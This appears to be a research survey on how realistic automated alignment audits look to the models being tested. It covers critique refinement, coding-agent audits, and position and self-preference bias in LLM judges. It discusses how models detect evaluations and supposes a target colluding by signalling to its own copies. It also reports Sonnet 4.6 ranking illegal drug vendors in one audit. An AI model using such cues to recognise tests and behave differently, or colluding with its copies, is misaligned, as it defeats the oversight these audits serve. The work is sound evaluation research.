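In companion work on chat conversations, researchers tried to improve the user's side of the transcript. They gave the auditor access to a base model, one trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant, and showed it many real user prompts to imitate. The audits tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The deployment transcripts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and involved users in strange or vulnerable situations.

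When the judge saw only the first user prompt from each transcript, the realism win rate rose from 23% to 47%. When it saw whole transcripts, the rate did not improve, which the judge's reasoning helps explain. The judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 21% of transcripts before the change and 7% after it, but it still often cited the harmful subject matter and how tidily the story unfolded. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it cited harmful subject matter but rarely a tidy story, so the tidiness seems to be a real flaw in the simulation. A better auditor could presumably learn to write messier conversations, but it couldn't stop the judge from treating harmful subject matter as a sign of a test without changing the subject.

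### Refining the audit step by step

Ahlqvist and colleagues put the target itself to work on the problem. Their method, *critique refinement*, revises each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user message or a tool result.
2. A separate copy of the target reads the conversation and the draft, and suggests how to make the transcript look more like real use.
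3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one more likely to come from real use.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each move and revised each draft twice. A copy of the target then picked one of the four in a knockout tournament. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 scenarios on each of four targets and compared the transcripts with 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions. The judge was again a copy of the target.

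| Target and judge | Ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Most of the gain seems to come from the criticism. On a subset of scenarios with Sonnet 4.6, revising a single draft over sixteen rounds raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing the best of up to eight unrevised drafts barely raised it. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain that each critique can point to a particular flaw for the auditor to remove, whereas extra drafts tend to share the same flaws.

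An auditor can also make a test look more real by drifting away from what it was meant to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had other models score how faithfully each audit followed its seed instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the scaling experiments, refinement lowered this score modestly for three of the targets, but from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5. The realism gains remained in scenarios where the score had not dropped much, so this drift doesn't explain the whole improvement.

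The researchers traced GPT-5.5's larger drop to its role as critic. In an experiment on ten scenarios, they replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the audits followed their instructions again only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. Opus 4.8 mentioned the specific aim of the test in about 49% of its critiques, and GPT-5.5 in about 9%.

Even when refined audits follow their instructions, they don't test quite the same thing as the originals. After refinement, the simulated users were less open about harmful intentions and put less pressure on the target, and the conversations built up more slowly. In one scenario, the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. The original audit made this explicit and opened with a request for MDMA, which every target refused. In Sonnet 4.6's refined version, the system prompt reads like one for ordinary shop software, and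 Sonnet 4.6 searched for vendors and returned a ranked list before it caught itself a turn later. The refined version may well be a better test, but lower evaluation awareness alone can't explain the change in behaviour, because the request was also less obviously harmful.

The study's second technique, DISH, replaces the simulated surroundings with a real coding agent such as Claude Code. The auditor still writes the user messages and tool results, but the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are real. On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the realism win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were two percentage points or less and could be due to chance. Combining DISH with refinement gave the highest rate for every target, though for GPT-5.5 the rate was still only 9%.

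### What the rate depends on

A realism win rate describes a judge, a synthetic set and a reference set together, rather than the evaluation transcripts alone, and changing any of the three can change the number. This is because the area under the ROC curve depends on how much two distributions of evidence overlap, and the evidence exists only in relation to a judge.

The choice of judge greatly affects the realism win rate. In an earlier version of the refinement experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran ordinary Petri audits on three Claude models, with the same auditor and nearly the same scenarios. The rate was 66% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the three, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. Each model was both target and judge, so Haiku 4.5's audits could have been more realistic than the others. A small experiment by Kissane and colleagues makes this unlikely. They audited Sonnet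 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 on the same scenario and had each model judge both sets of transcripts. The rate depended heavily on which model was the judge and hardly at all on which was the target.

For the same reason, the rows of the refinement table are not comparable. The 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Opus 4.8 don't show that Sonnet 4.6 received more realistic audits, since Opus 4.8 may be better at spotting audits. Within a row the judge stays the same, so the before-and-after comparison is fairer.

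The realism win rate depends on the synthetic set even when the judge, the auditor and the tool stay the same. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 14% over the 149 general scenarios but 1% over the coding scenarios. For Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 10% and 9%. An average over scenarios therefore depends as much on which scenarios the researchers chose as on the tool that simulated them.

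The choice of reference set affects the win rate because the judge can use any difference between the two transcripts that goes with being a test. Kissane and colleagues worried that, against everyday coding sessions, a judge could pick out the test by its higher stakes. For the shutdown scenario, they therefore used a second reference set of 10 Claude Code sessions, 10 WildChat conversations with harmful requests and 10 WildChat conversations with users in unusual or vulnerable situations. This set is a fairer comparison for alarming scenarios, though a harmful chat is still not much like a coding agent that faces shutdown. Sonnet 4.5 also tends to mistake real harmful conversations for tests, so a test transcript is more likely to be judged real when paired with one of these than with an ordinary transcript.

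The rate depends on how the researcher forms the pairs, even with the same judge, evaluation transcripts and reference set. Ahlqvist and colleagues took the first user message from 50 real Claude Code sessions and had Petri simulate the rest of each session. When Sonnet 4.6 compared each refined simulation with the session it imitated, fewer than 20% of the simulations passed. When it compared each simulation with all 50 sessions, 33% did.

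Signal detection theory offers a plausible explanation. Under the difference model in the previous section, the evidence for the two items varies independently. When both transcripts concern the same task, much of the variation is shared, because an odd request makes both look less authentic. The shared part cancels when the judge compares them, so the standard deviation of the difference falls from √2 to √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the evidence for the two transcripts. For an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the pass rate from 24% to 16%, even though the transcripts are no less realistic.

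This also helps in comparing the simulations with those of Souly and colleagues, who matched the overall mix of tasks. Their best judge let 38% of simulated transcripts pass. The nearest equivalent is the comparison of audits inside a real coding agent with all 50 sessions, where the rate was 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 29% for Opus 4.8. The newer models seem to detect flaws in the environment that older ones missed, though the studies used different prompts and transcripts. If so, a simulation that passes today may not pass with the next model.

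In spring 2026, Menon tested the metric and found that the realism win rate also changes with the order of the transcripts, far more for Sonnet 4.5 than for Opus 4.5.

One way to address these problems is to measure real transcripts on the same scale. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real coding sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them towards a test. They compared the continued sessions and the originals with 30 other real sessions. Ten of the 30 contained known misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour would not give the audits away. The originals won 43% of their pairs and the continued sessions won 42%. Petri audits that the auditor had written from scratch won 29%.

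The 42% win rate doesn't show that the judge could tell the continued sessions from real use, because the original sessions did no better with this judge and reference set. The average difference between a continued session and its original was only 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval from −4.0 to +1.5). But each continued session opens with real text, and the auditor added at most three exchanges with the target, so the judge may have found no difference because there was little synthetic text to detect. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also seems lenient, since it let 29% of the from-scratch audits pass. The comparison used ten original sessions, and a larger sample with a stronger judge would be more convincing.

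### Optimising against the judge

In critique refinement, copies of the target, the model being audited, write the feedback, choose between the drafts and judge the finished transcript. This makes sense because the aim is to stop the target from recognising the test, so a clue that only some other model would notice does no harm. But the realism win rate is a proxy for what the target would recognise during the test itself. Refinement may raise the rate by fixing flaws that the target would have noticed, or by exploiting quirks in how the target answers questions about realism.

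Part of this problem is ordinary selection bias, which held-out transcripts can remove. Ahlqvist and colleagues encountered it when testing whether a longer audit would do as well as refinement with similar compute. They let the auditor go back and try alternatives, which produced several branches per audit, and picked the branch with the highest realism win rate. That win rate partly reflects luck, so using the same comparisons to select and score the branch would overstate its realism. They therefore selected the branch using half of the deployment transcripts, scored it against the other half, and averaged the results over every balanced split.

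| Target and judge | Ordinary Petri | Best branch, same transcripts | Best branch, held-out transcripts | Critique refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.9% | 25.8% | 17.6% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

About half of the apparent gain over ordinary Petri was luck for Sonnet 4.6, and all of it was for Opus 4.8, since the selected Opus 4.8 branches did no better than ordinary audits on transcripts that weren't used to select them.

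Critique refinement doesn't have this particular problem, because it compares drafts with each other and never uses the deployment transcripts that later serve as the reference set. In that sense, the reference set is already held out, but the judge is not. New deployment transcripts would remove any luck that came from the old ones, but the judge would still favor and overlook the same things in every new pair.

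Suppose that half the variance in a judge's evidence comes from features that would affect any model's judgment and half from the judge's own quirks. If the judge picks the best of four random drafts, the winner's evidence will average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for that judge, but only 0.51 for a second judge with different quirks. Half of the improvement is therefore specific to the first judge, and testing that judge on more held-out transcripts would not reveal this.

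The even split is hypothetical, and selection alone had little effect in the experiment with unrevised drafts. But the target's critiques could introduce the same bias by steering the auditor towards whatever the target happens to find convincing.

The best available check is to change the judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Refinement and DISH each still raised the win rate, and the combination still had the highest rate, so the gains are not only a product of one model's quirks. But the absolute rates changed with the judge, and the check covered two targets and only the coding scenarios, not the 149 scenarios behind the main result. Models from different companies may also share some blind spots, since they learn from much of the same text.

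A measure that doesn't use the target as judge gives some further support. One researcher, without knowing which transcripts came from refined audits, read 65 that at least one automated scorer had flagged for signs of evaluation awareness and rated how clearly the target had said it was in a test. If transcripts that no scorer flagged count as showing no awareness, the refined audit had the lower rating in 31 of the 52 scenarios, the higher in 4, and the same in 17. This shows that targets talked about tests less often during refined audits, which is closer to the real aim than a ranking after the fact. It can't show whether targets also recognised fewer tests without mentioning it, and the critiques may have been best at removing the kind of clue that models mention.

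The target's influence would be more serious if the target had a motive to interfere. For example, a model trying to recognise future tests could recommend changes that signal to other copies of itself, then rank the resulting transcripts as realistic. The realism win rate would rise while the tests became easier to recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such reasoning but did not investigate further, because they expect collusion by current models to be discoverable. Using an unrelated model as the judge might catch a crude signal. To remove the target's influence entirely, the researchers would also have to replace it as critic and selector, and the audits would then be tailored to what another model judges realistic instead of what the target does.

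## Position bias in language model judges

In the difference model, position bias is a nonzero threshold k. The threshold is positive for a judge that leans towards the second transcript and negative for one that leans towards the first.

### An experiment on order

Menon studied how order affects the realism win rate for the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), a mentoring programme. Claude Sonnet 4, as Petri's auditor, produced ten evaluation transcripts with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. In five of them, Haiku 4.5 learns partway through a coding project that a script will shut it down and replace it with a newer model. In the other five, it finds a system that logs its actions. The reference set was ten WildChat conversations about complex technical tasks. The judges were Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and both could reason before answering.

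Each judge compared every evaluation transcript with every deployment transcript in both orders, three times per order. With five evaluation transcripts in each scenario, that makes 300 comparisons per scenario.

Both judges picked the evaluation transcript more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning also changed with the order. It wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when that transcript came first, but praised its "standard engineering practices" when it came second. Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar bias with audits that drew on Kissane and colleagues' library of real codebases and prompts.

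Menon did not calculate sensitivity, but the formulas for pairs make it possible. Suppose, for illustration, that Sonnet 4.5's win rate was 18% with the evaluation transcript first and 54% with it second, a gap near the middle of the measured range. The judge's accuracy is then 82% when the authentic transcript is second and 46% when it is first, and the z-scores are 0.915 and −0.100. Their sum divided by √2 gives a d′ of 0.58, and their difference divided by √2 gives a k of 0.72. The balanced win rate is 36%, compared with 34% for the same d′ and no bias.

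The correction is small compared with the sampling error. If all 300 comparisons were independent, the standard error of the 36% would be about 2.6 points, and the true error is probably larger because the comparisons reuse five evaluation transcripts. But the correction could be larger elsewhere in Menon's results. Sonnet 4.5's balanced win rates ranged from 28% to 45%, and if the 43-point gap occurred in the 28% case, removing the bias would lower that rate to 22%.

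Opus 4.5's balanced win rates were between 4.4% and 7%, so 3% and 11% can serve as illustrative rates for the two orders. The same formulas then give a d′ of 2.2 and a k of 0.46. The gap between the orders is less than a quarter of Sonnet 4.5's, but k is almost two-thirds as large. Opus 4.5 seems less biased mostly because it is more accurate, so few pairs are close enough for the bias to decide. Because Opus 4.5 never picked the evaluation transcript in a pilot run on the audits with real codebases, even in the favoured second slot, no position bias could have shown up there, whatever its k.

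### Slot, label and example answer

At least three things in a prompt can bias a judge towards one transcript: the transcript's position, its label, and the example answer that shows the judge how to reply. Menon's prompt labels the first transcript "transcript_0" and the second "transcript_1". The judge must rank them from least to most realistic. The prompt gives "1,0" as an example answer and states that this would make transcript_0 the most realistic.

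The example answer therefore names the first transcript. A judge that copied it would favour the first slot, so the example doesn't explain a preference for the second. The example may still have had an effect that a stronger influence outweighed.

The answer format may also contribute to the bias. The ranking runs from least to most realistic, so the ordinary counting order "0,1" names the second transcript as the real one. A judge that defaults to counting order when unsure would be biased in the direction Menon observed. Sonnet 4.5's reasoning suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since its assessment of the transcript had changed before it wrote the ranking.

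Swapping the transcripts does not show whether a judge's bias comes from position or label, because the first transcript is always labeled transcript_0. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) notes the same limitation for multiple-choice tests, where moving the correct answer from A to D changes both its label and its position.

Most of the evidence on labels also comes from multiple choice, and it is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that moved the labels between positions and found that the label mattered more than the position. But in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models that wrote multiple-choice questions without labels put the correct answer first more often than they did with labels. Removing labels could therefore reduce label bias but increase position bias.

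There is less evidence on the effect of examples. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that worked examples whose answers are spread evenly across the labels may worsen position bias in models below a trillion parameters, even though an even spread seems an obvious safeguard. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a single pair of programs for which a Qwen3 judge chose B under a neutral prompt and A under a prompt written to favour A. This shows that wording can change a verdict, but such a prompt is much less subtle than an example of the answer format.

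Three versions of the prompt would be enough to separate the causes, if their effects on k simply add up. Let s be the push towards the second slot, l the push towards the label transcript_1, and e the push towards whichever transcript the example names. Then:

usual prompt: k₁ = s + l − e

labels exchanged, same example: k₂ = s − l + e

usual labels, example reversed: k₃ = s + l + e

The slot effect s is (k₁ + k₂)/2, the label effect l is (k₃ − k₂)/2, and the example effect e is (k₃ − k₁)/2. Any habit of answering in counting order would be included in l. A fourth version with the ranking requested from most to least realistic would separate this habit from the label effect, because "0,1" would then pick transcript_0 as the more realistic.

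Position bias also depends on where other material appears in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The summaries were nearly equal in length, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, but favoured the second when the article came after them. The labels A and B kept the same positions throughout, so a fixed preference for one label can't explain the reversal. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A value of k therefore applies only to the judge and prompt used to measure it, and a researcher who edits the prompt has to measure k again.

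### The four outcomes of a swapped pair

A judge that sees the same pair in both orders can be right both times, be wrong both times, pick the first slot both times, or pick the second slot both times. In the last two cases, it picks a different transcript in each order.

The two win rates alone don't determine how often each outcome occurs. The table uses illustrative rates of 18% and 54%. In the middle column, the evidence for each transcript is the same in both orders. In the last column, the judge draws fresh evidence each time, as if the two answers came from unrelated pairs of equal difficulty.

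| Outcome | Same evidence in both orders | Fresh evidence each time |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 46% | 38% |
| Wrong both times | 18% | 10% |
| Always first | 0% | 8% |
| Always second | 36% | 44% |

With fixed evidence and a positive k, the judge never picks the first slot in both orders. It picks the second slot in both orders whenever the difference in evidence is smaller than k. If both patterns occur, something other than a constant k is changing the verdicts. The answers may vary randomly between calls, or reading one transcript first may change how the judge weighs the other.

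In both columns, "always second" exceeds "always first" by 36 points, the same as the gap between the two win rates. The two gaps are equal for any judge, because pairs that it gets right both times or wrong both times add equally to both win rates. The difference between "always second" and "always first" therefore measures bias, while their sum, often called the flip rate, also includes random variation.

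Zarei and colleagues' results show why the distinction matters. Neither summary in their pairs was known to be better, so they could not tell right from wrong, but they did count the two slot outcomes:

| Judge | Article before: always first | Article before: always second | Article after: always first | Article after: always second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |
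| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |

GPT-OSS-120b was inconsistent but hardly biased when the article came after the summaries. It changed its verdict on almost a quarter of the pairs but favoured the second slot by only one point. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict on 53% of the pairs, nearly always towards the first slot.

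Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, used pairs with a known right answer. They took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and had a language model add one methodological flaw to a copy of each. The judge saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs. These figures imply that it chose the same position twice in about 46% of pairs and was wrong both times in about 11%. For the newer Opus 5, the choice depended on the order in between 16% and 20% of pairs.

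These shares would be lower in an ordinary sample of pairs, because the researchers removed many pairs that other models had solved in both orders. When a model was right in only one order, that order usually put the original design first, so these judges were biased towards the first slot, unlike Menon's.

Ebadian and colleagues also checked whether the models were guessing on these pairs. They gave another model a description of the flaw and the judge's explanation from the order in which the judge had been right. Opus 4.6 had identified the flaw in 92% of these cases. This counts against the guessing model of order effects, in which an undecided judge picks a slot without a reason. A shifted threshold fits better, since the judge can notice the flaw in both orders and still give it too little weight in one. But the researchers suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how a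 model judges the original. If so, the evidence would change with the order.

### False preferences between equally good answers

A more direct way to measure position bias is to give the judge pairs in which neither answer is better. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) includes this test in a "Judge Datasheet", a set of measurements to take before relying on a judge. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in darkness. For a judge, dark current is how often it names a winner between two empty or two identical answers, even though it is allowed to declare a tie.

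The next test uses pairs of answers that cover the same items on a checklist in different words. Any preference here is false by the standard of the checklist. Usami and colleagues call it *stable* if the judge picks the same answer in both orders and *positional* if it picks the same slot. They tested three open-weight models on 60 such pairs each:

| Judge | Dark current | Stable preference | Positional preference | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
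|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 45% | 53% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 0% | 8% | 35% | 57% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both named a winner in at least 99% of presentations, so the overall rate of false preferences hardly distinguishes them. Llama-3.1-8B almost always chose by slot, while Qwen2.5-14B did so in about half of the pairs and consistently preferred one wording in most of the others. A consistent preference for one wording may not be an error if wording is part of what the judge should assess.

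A researcher could test a realism judge in a similar way, by showing it two authentic transcripts in both orders and asking which one is real. Because both are authentic, the judge's sensitivity doesn't affect the result, and the share of "first" answers is Φ(−k/√2). At a k of 0.72, the judge would name the second transcript in 69% of pairs. The two transcripts should differ, because a test with identical transcripts could miss a serious bias. Qwen2.5-14B never named a winner between identical answers but chose by position in half of the pairs with different wording.

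Usami and colleagues also told Qwen2.5-32B to declare a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording or style. Its false preferences fell from 26% of presentations to none. But when one answer did cover one more checklist item, correct verdicts fell from 94% to 50%, and the rest were ties. They conclude that the prompt moved the criterion without changing how well the judge could tell answers apart. The results fit this but can't confirm it, because Qwen2.5-32B made no wrong choices under either prompt, and d′ has no finite estimate without them.

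### How biased current judges are

Position bias has been a known problem since language model judges became popular. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues documented it in 2023, when they introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. Newer models are often less biased, but not always.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost exactly the same answers when it saw the same pairs again, so repeating a test in the same order can't reveal position bias.

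Opus 4.6 looks unbiased in these results, but its answers depended on the order of the items in nearly half of the pairs in Ebadian and colleagues' benchmark. One likely reason is that those pairs are much harder. With a k of 0.72, a judge is 18 points away from an even split between the slots if its d′ is 0.58, but only 2.5 points away if its d′ is 3. A judge that seems unbiased on easy pairs may therefore be strongly biased on hard ones, and pairs get harder as the synthetic transcripts become more realistic.

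GPT-5.4 was among the more biased judges on MT-Bench. But when *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot answers that contained advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only one with no detectable position bias in either of two conditions. Most of the others favoured the version shown second, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured the one shown first.

Reasoning may explain part of these differences, because Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and six other models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, larger models were less biased, and models that reasoned at length were nearly unaffected by position. However, Menon's judges were biased even though they reasoned before answering. Reasoning is worth switching on, but it doesn't replace measuring the bias with the study's own prompt and kind of material.

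### Four remedies

A researcher can randomise the order, balance it, discard inconsistent pairs or model the bias. The table shows the pass rate that each method would give on average for two judges. The first is the illustrative judge from Menon's experiment, with win rates of 18% and 54%. The second, from the section on pairs, has a d′ of 1.5, a k of 2 and win rates of 1% and 64%.

| Remedy | Judge with k = 0.72 | Judge with k = 2 |
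|---|---|---|
| Random order | 36% | 32% |
| Balanced order | 36% | 32% |
| Discarding inconsistent pairs, same evidence in both orders | 28% | 2% |
| Discarding inconsistent pairs, fresh evidence each time | 20% | 1% |
| Modelling the bias | 34% | 14% |

Modelling gives the pass rate that the same judge would have without bias, provided that the difference model is right.

**Random order** means showing each pair once and randomly choosing which transcript comes first. The expected pass rate is the same as with a balanced order, but the split between the orders will rarely be exactly even. If 60 of 100 evaluation transcripts happened to come second, the first judge's expected pass rate would be almost 40%.

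Balancing the order removes this extra variation, but the pass rate is still too high when a biased judge has any sensitivity, for the reason given in the section on pairs.

In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in rankings of language models. They represent a judge's sensitivity as the slope relating the difference in quality between two answers to the judge's choices. If a researcher averages over both orders and ignores position, the estimated slope is about 1 − D² times the true slope for answers of similar quality. D is the share of equally good pairs in which the judge picks the first answer, minus the share in which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer in 90% of such pairs has a D of 0.8 and seems to have about 36% of its true sensitivity.

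Liu and colleagues use a logistic curve. With the normal curves of the difference model, the corresponding factor is e^(−k²/4), which is 0.88 for the first judge in the table. This judge's true d′ is 0.58, but applying the formula for an unbiased judge to its average accuracy of 64% gives 0.51. The approximation works well only when d′ is small.

The effect also appeared in real judgments. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions and used it to predict the loss of sensitivity on another. The predicted and observed losses agreed closely for 15 judges, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. For Llama-4-Scout, the sensitivity estimated by averaging both orders was 54% of the estimate from a statistical model with a position term.

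**Discarding inconsistent pairs** means keeping only the pairs in which the judge picks the same transcript both times. This makes the pass rate too low for any judge with some sensitivity, the opposite of the error from balancing. The pairs that the judge decides by position are mostly close ones, in which the synthetic transcript had a good chance of passing, so removing them leaves the pairs that the judge finds easy. For the second judge in the table, the pass rate is 1% or 2% instead of 14%.

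Discarding the pairs that a judge decides by position can change results a great deal. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines how often models choose machine-written text, discarding such items changed this share by 14.5 percentage points on average and by up to 42. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials but in 83% of the items that it decided consistently. Anyone who discards pairs should therefore report how many. Counting each inconsistent pair as half a pass instead gives the same pass rate as a balanced order.

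Counting a judge as correct only if it picks the real item in both orders has a similar problem. A judge that guesses at random scores 25% and one that always picks the same slot scores 0%, although both have a d′ of 0.

Offering a tie can also reduce inconsistency, but it may alter the bias it is meant to reveal. When Zarei and colleagues added the option "equal", DeepSeek-V3.1 used it for only one pair out of 1,200 with the article first, yet the share of pairs on which its answer depended on the order rose from 53% to 70%. Adding the option alone raised this share in six of eight combinations of judge and layout. The option worked much better when the judge also had to assess the summaries on separate criteria and write an analysis of each before choosing, though the judges then called most pairs equal in both orders. A "cannot tell" answer is still useful for checking whether a judge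 guesses, but a k measured with it may not apply to a prompt without it.

**Modelling the bias** means estimating d′ and k from the accuracy in each order, then calculating the pass rate at k = 0. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves for a logistic version of the model that the two orders together determine the judge's preference and its position bias, while a single order gives only their sum. The two orders can use different pairs, but using the same pairs keeps differences between pairs from looking like an order effect.

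If the judge also states how strongly it prefers its choice, the calculation works for each pair separately. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2, when the first item is much better, to −2, when the second is. If the verdict is v₁ with an item in the first slot and v₂ after the swap, the preference for that item is (v₁ − v₂)/2 and the slot bias is (v₁ + v₂)/2. This method treats the steps between verdicts as equal and works poorly near the ends of the scale, where a judge cannot express a stronger preference.

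Modelling bias can make results less accurate. In a simulation from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) with an unbiased judge, a ranking method with bias terms found 79% of the best items, compared with 86% for a method without them. The loss should be much smaller for the pair formulas, which estimate only d′ and k from many answers. Modelling bias also can't recover information that is missing from the judge's answers. Liu and colleagues describe one judge that chose the first answer in more than 99% of its judgments on swapped pairs, and no formula can turn those judgments into a useful measure of realism.

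For a realism win rate, it seems best to show every pair in both orders, keep all the answers and calculate d′ and k. If k is small, the balanced rate will be close to the corrected one. If k is large, changing the prompt or the judge is safer than relying on the correction. Neither swapping the order nor applying the correction removes a preference that stays with the same transcript in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that swapping can identify a position effect but cannot separate an item's quality from a bias towards one of its features, such as its length.

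## Self-preference and other preferences that survive swapping the order

A *content preference* is a judge's tendency to favour a certain kind of transcript in either slot, such as one that is long, has a polite user or contains prose similar to the judge's own. The judge's answers will therefore look consistent when the order is swapped.

Suppose the judge adds a bonus s to its evidence for every synthetic item, for a reason unrelated to authenticity. The evidence for synthetic items then averages s instead of 0, and the difference model gives:

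accuracy when the authentic item is first = Φ((d′ − s − k)/√2)

accuracy when the authentic item is second = Φ((d′ − s + k)/√2)

The formulas for pairs still recover k, but they now give d′ − s instead of d′. Both accuracies depend on d′ and s only through this difference, so neither balancing the order nor collecting more pairs can separate them. The illustrative win rates for Sonnet 4.5 in the previous section gave a d′ of 0.58. A judge with a d′ of 1.18 and a bonus of 0.6 for synthetic transcripts would give the same answers, and so would one with a d′ of 0.28 and a penalty of 0.3. With no preference of either kind, the first judge would pass 20% of the synthetic transcripts and the second 42%. Showing the transcripts one at a time doesn't help, because the bonus moves the whole synthetic curve towards the authentic one.

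In one sense d′ − s is this judge's sensitivity, since it is the distance between the two curves, and it predicts the judge's answers well. But s comes from one judge's tastes, so it is a mistake to treat the pass rate as a fact about the synthetic transcripts or to expect another judge to agree. Estimating s requires changing something other than the order, such as who wrote the text or who judges it.

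### Recognition, familiarity and preference

Most research on content preferences concerns *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote. This differs from *self-recognition*, a judge's ability to tell that it wrote a text, and from *familiarity*, its tendency to find text natural because the text is easy to predict. Researchers measure familiarity with the probability that the judge assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), or with *perplexity*, which is low when the text is predictable. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so familiarity could cause self-preference even in a model that cannot recognise its own text.

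When a judge is choosing the better of two answers, recognition and familiarity could both favour its own answer. In a realism test they should have opposite effects. The judge knows that one transcript is synthetic, so if it recognises its own writing in the user's messages, it should reject that transcript as the fake, which makes s negative and lowers the pass rate. If it finds the writing natural without recognising it, s is positive and the pass rate rises. The effect of a preference for quality is unclear. Quality might even count against a transcript, since Kissane and colleagues' judge often gave excessive cleanness as a reason for suspicion.

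Recognition helps the judge only when it concerns the user messages and tool results, which the auditor makes up. A model wrote the assistant's turns in real sessions too, so recognising those doesn't help the judge tell whether the user was real.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models had some ability to recognise their own summaries, and that this ability went along with self-preference. Later results disagree. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models picked the answer they considered best, regardless of its origin. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) calls the question contested, but notes that trained classifiers can attribute text to its source model with high accuracy, so the text carries traces of its source whether or not models can use them.

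*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extensive negative result. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged whether each text from all ten models was their own. A model that always answered no would have been right 90% of the time, but average accuracy was 82% for the shorter texts and 72% for the longer ones. When the models had to name the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10–11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

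The yes/no result is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy mixes sensitivity with the criterion. A model that claimed 60% of its own texts and 30% of the others' would be right only 69% of the time, far below the 90% baseline, yet its d′ would be 0.78. The naming result is harder to explain away, but at least 94% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, and such a strong bias could also hide some ability. A realism judge, however, only needs to detect that a model wrote a user's message, not identify which one.

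### Self-preference with quality held equal

A judge that picks its own answers may be right, because those answers may be better. Early studies often did not account for this possibility. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments, which serve as a proxy for the answers' true quality. Later studies have introduced stricter controls.

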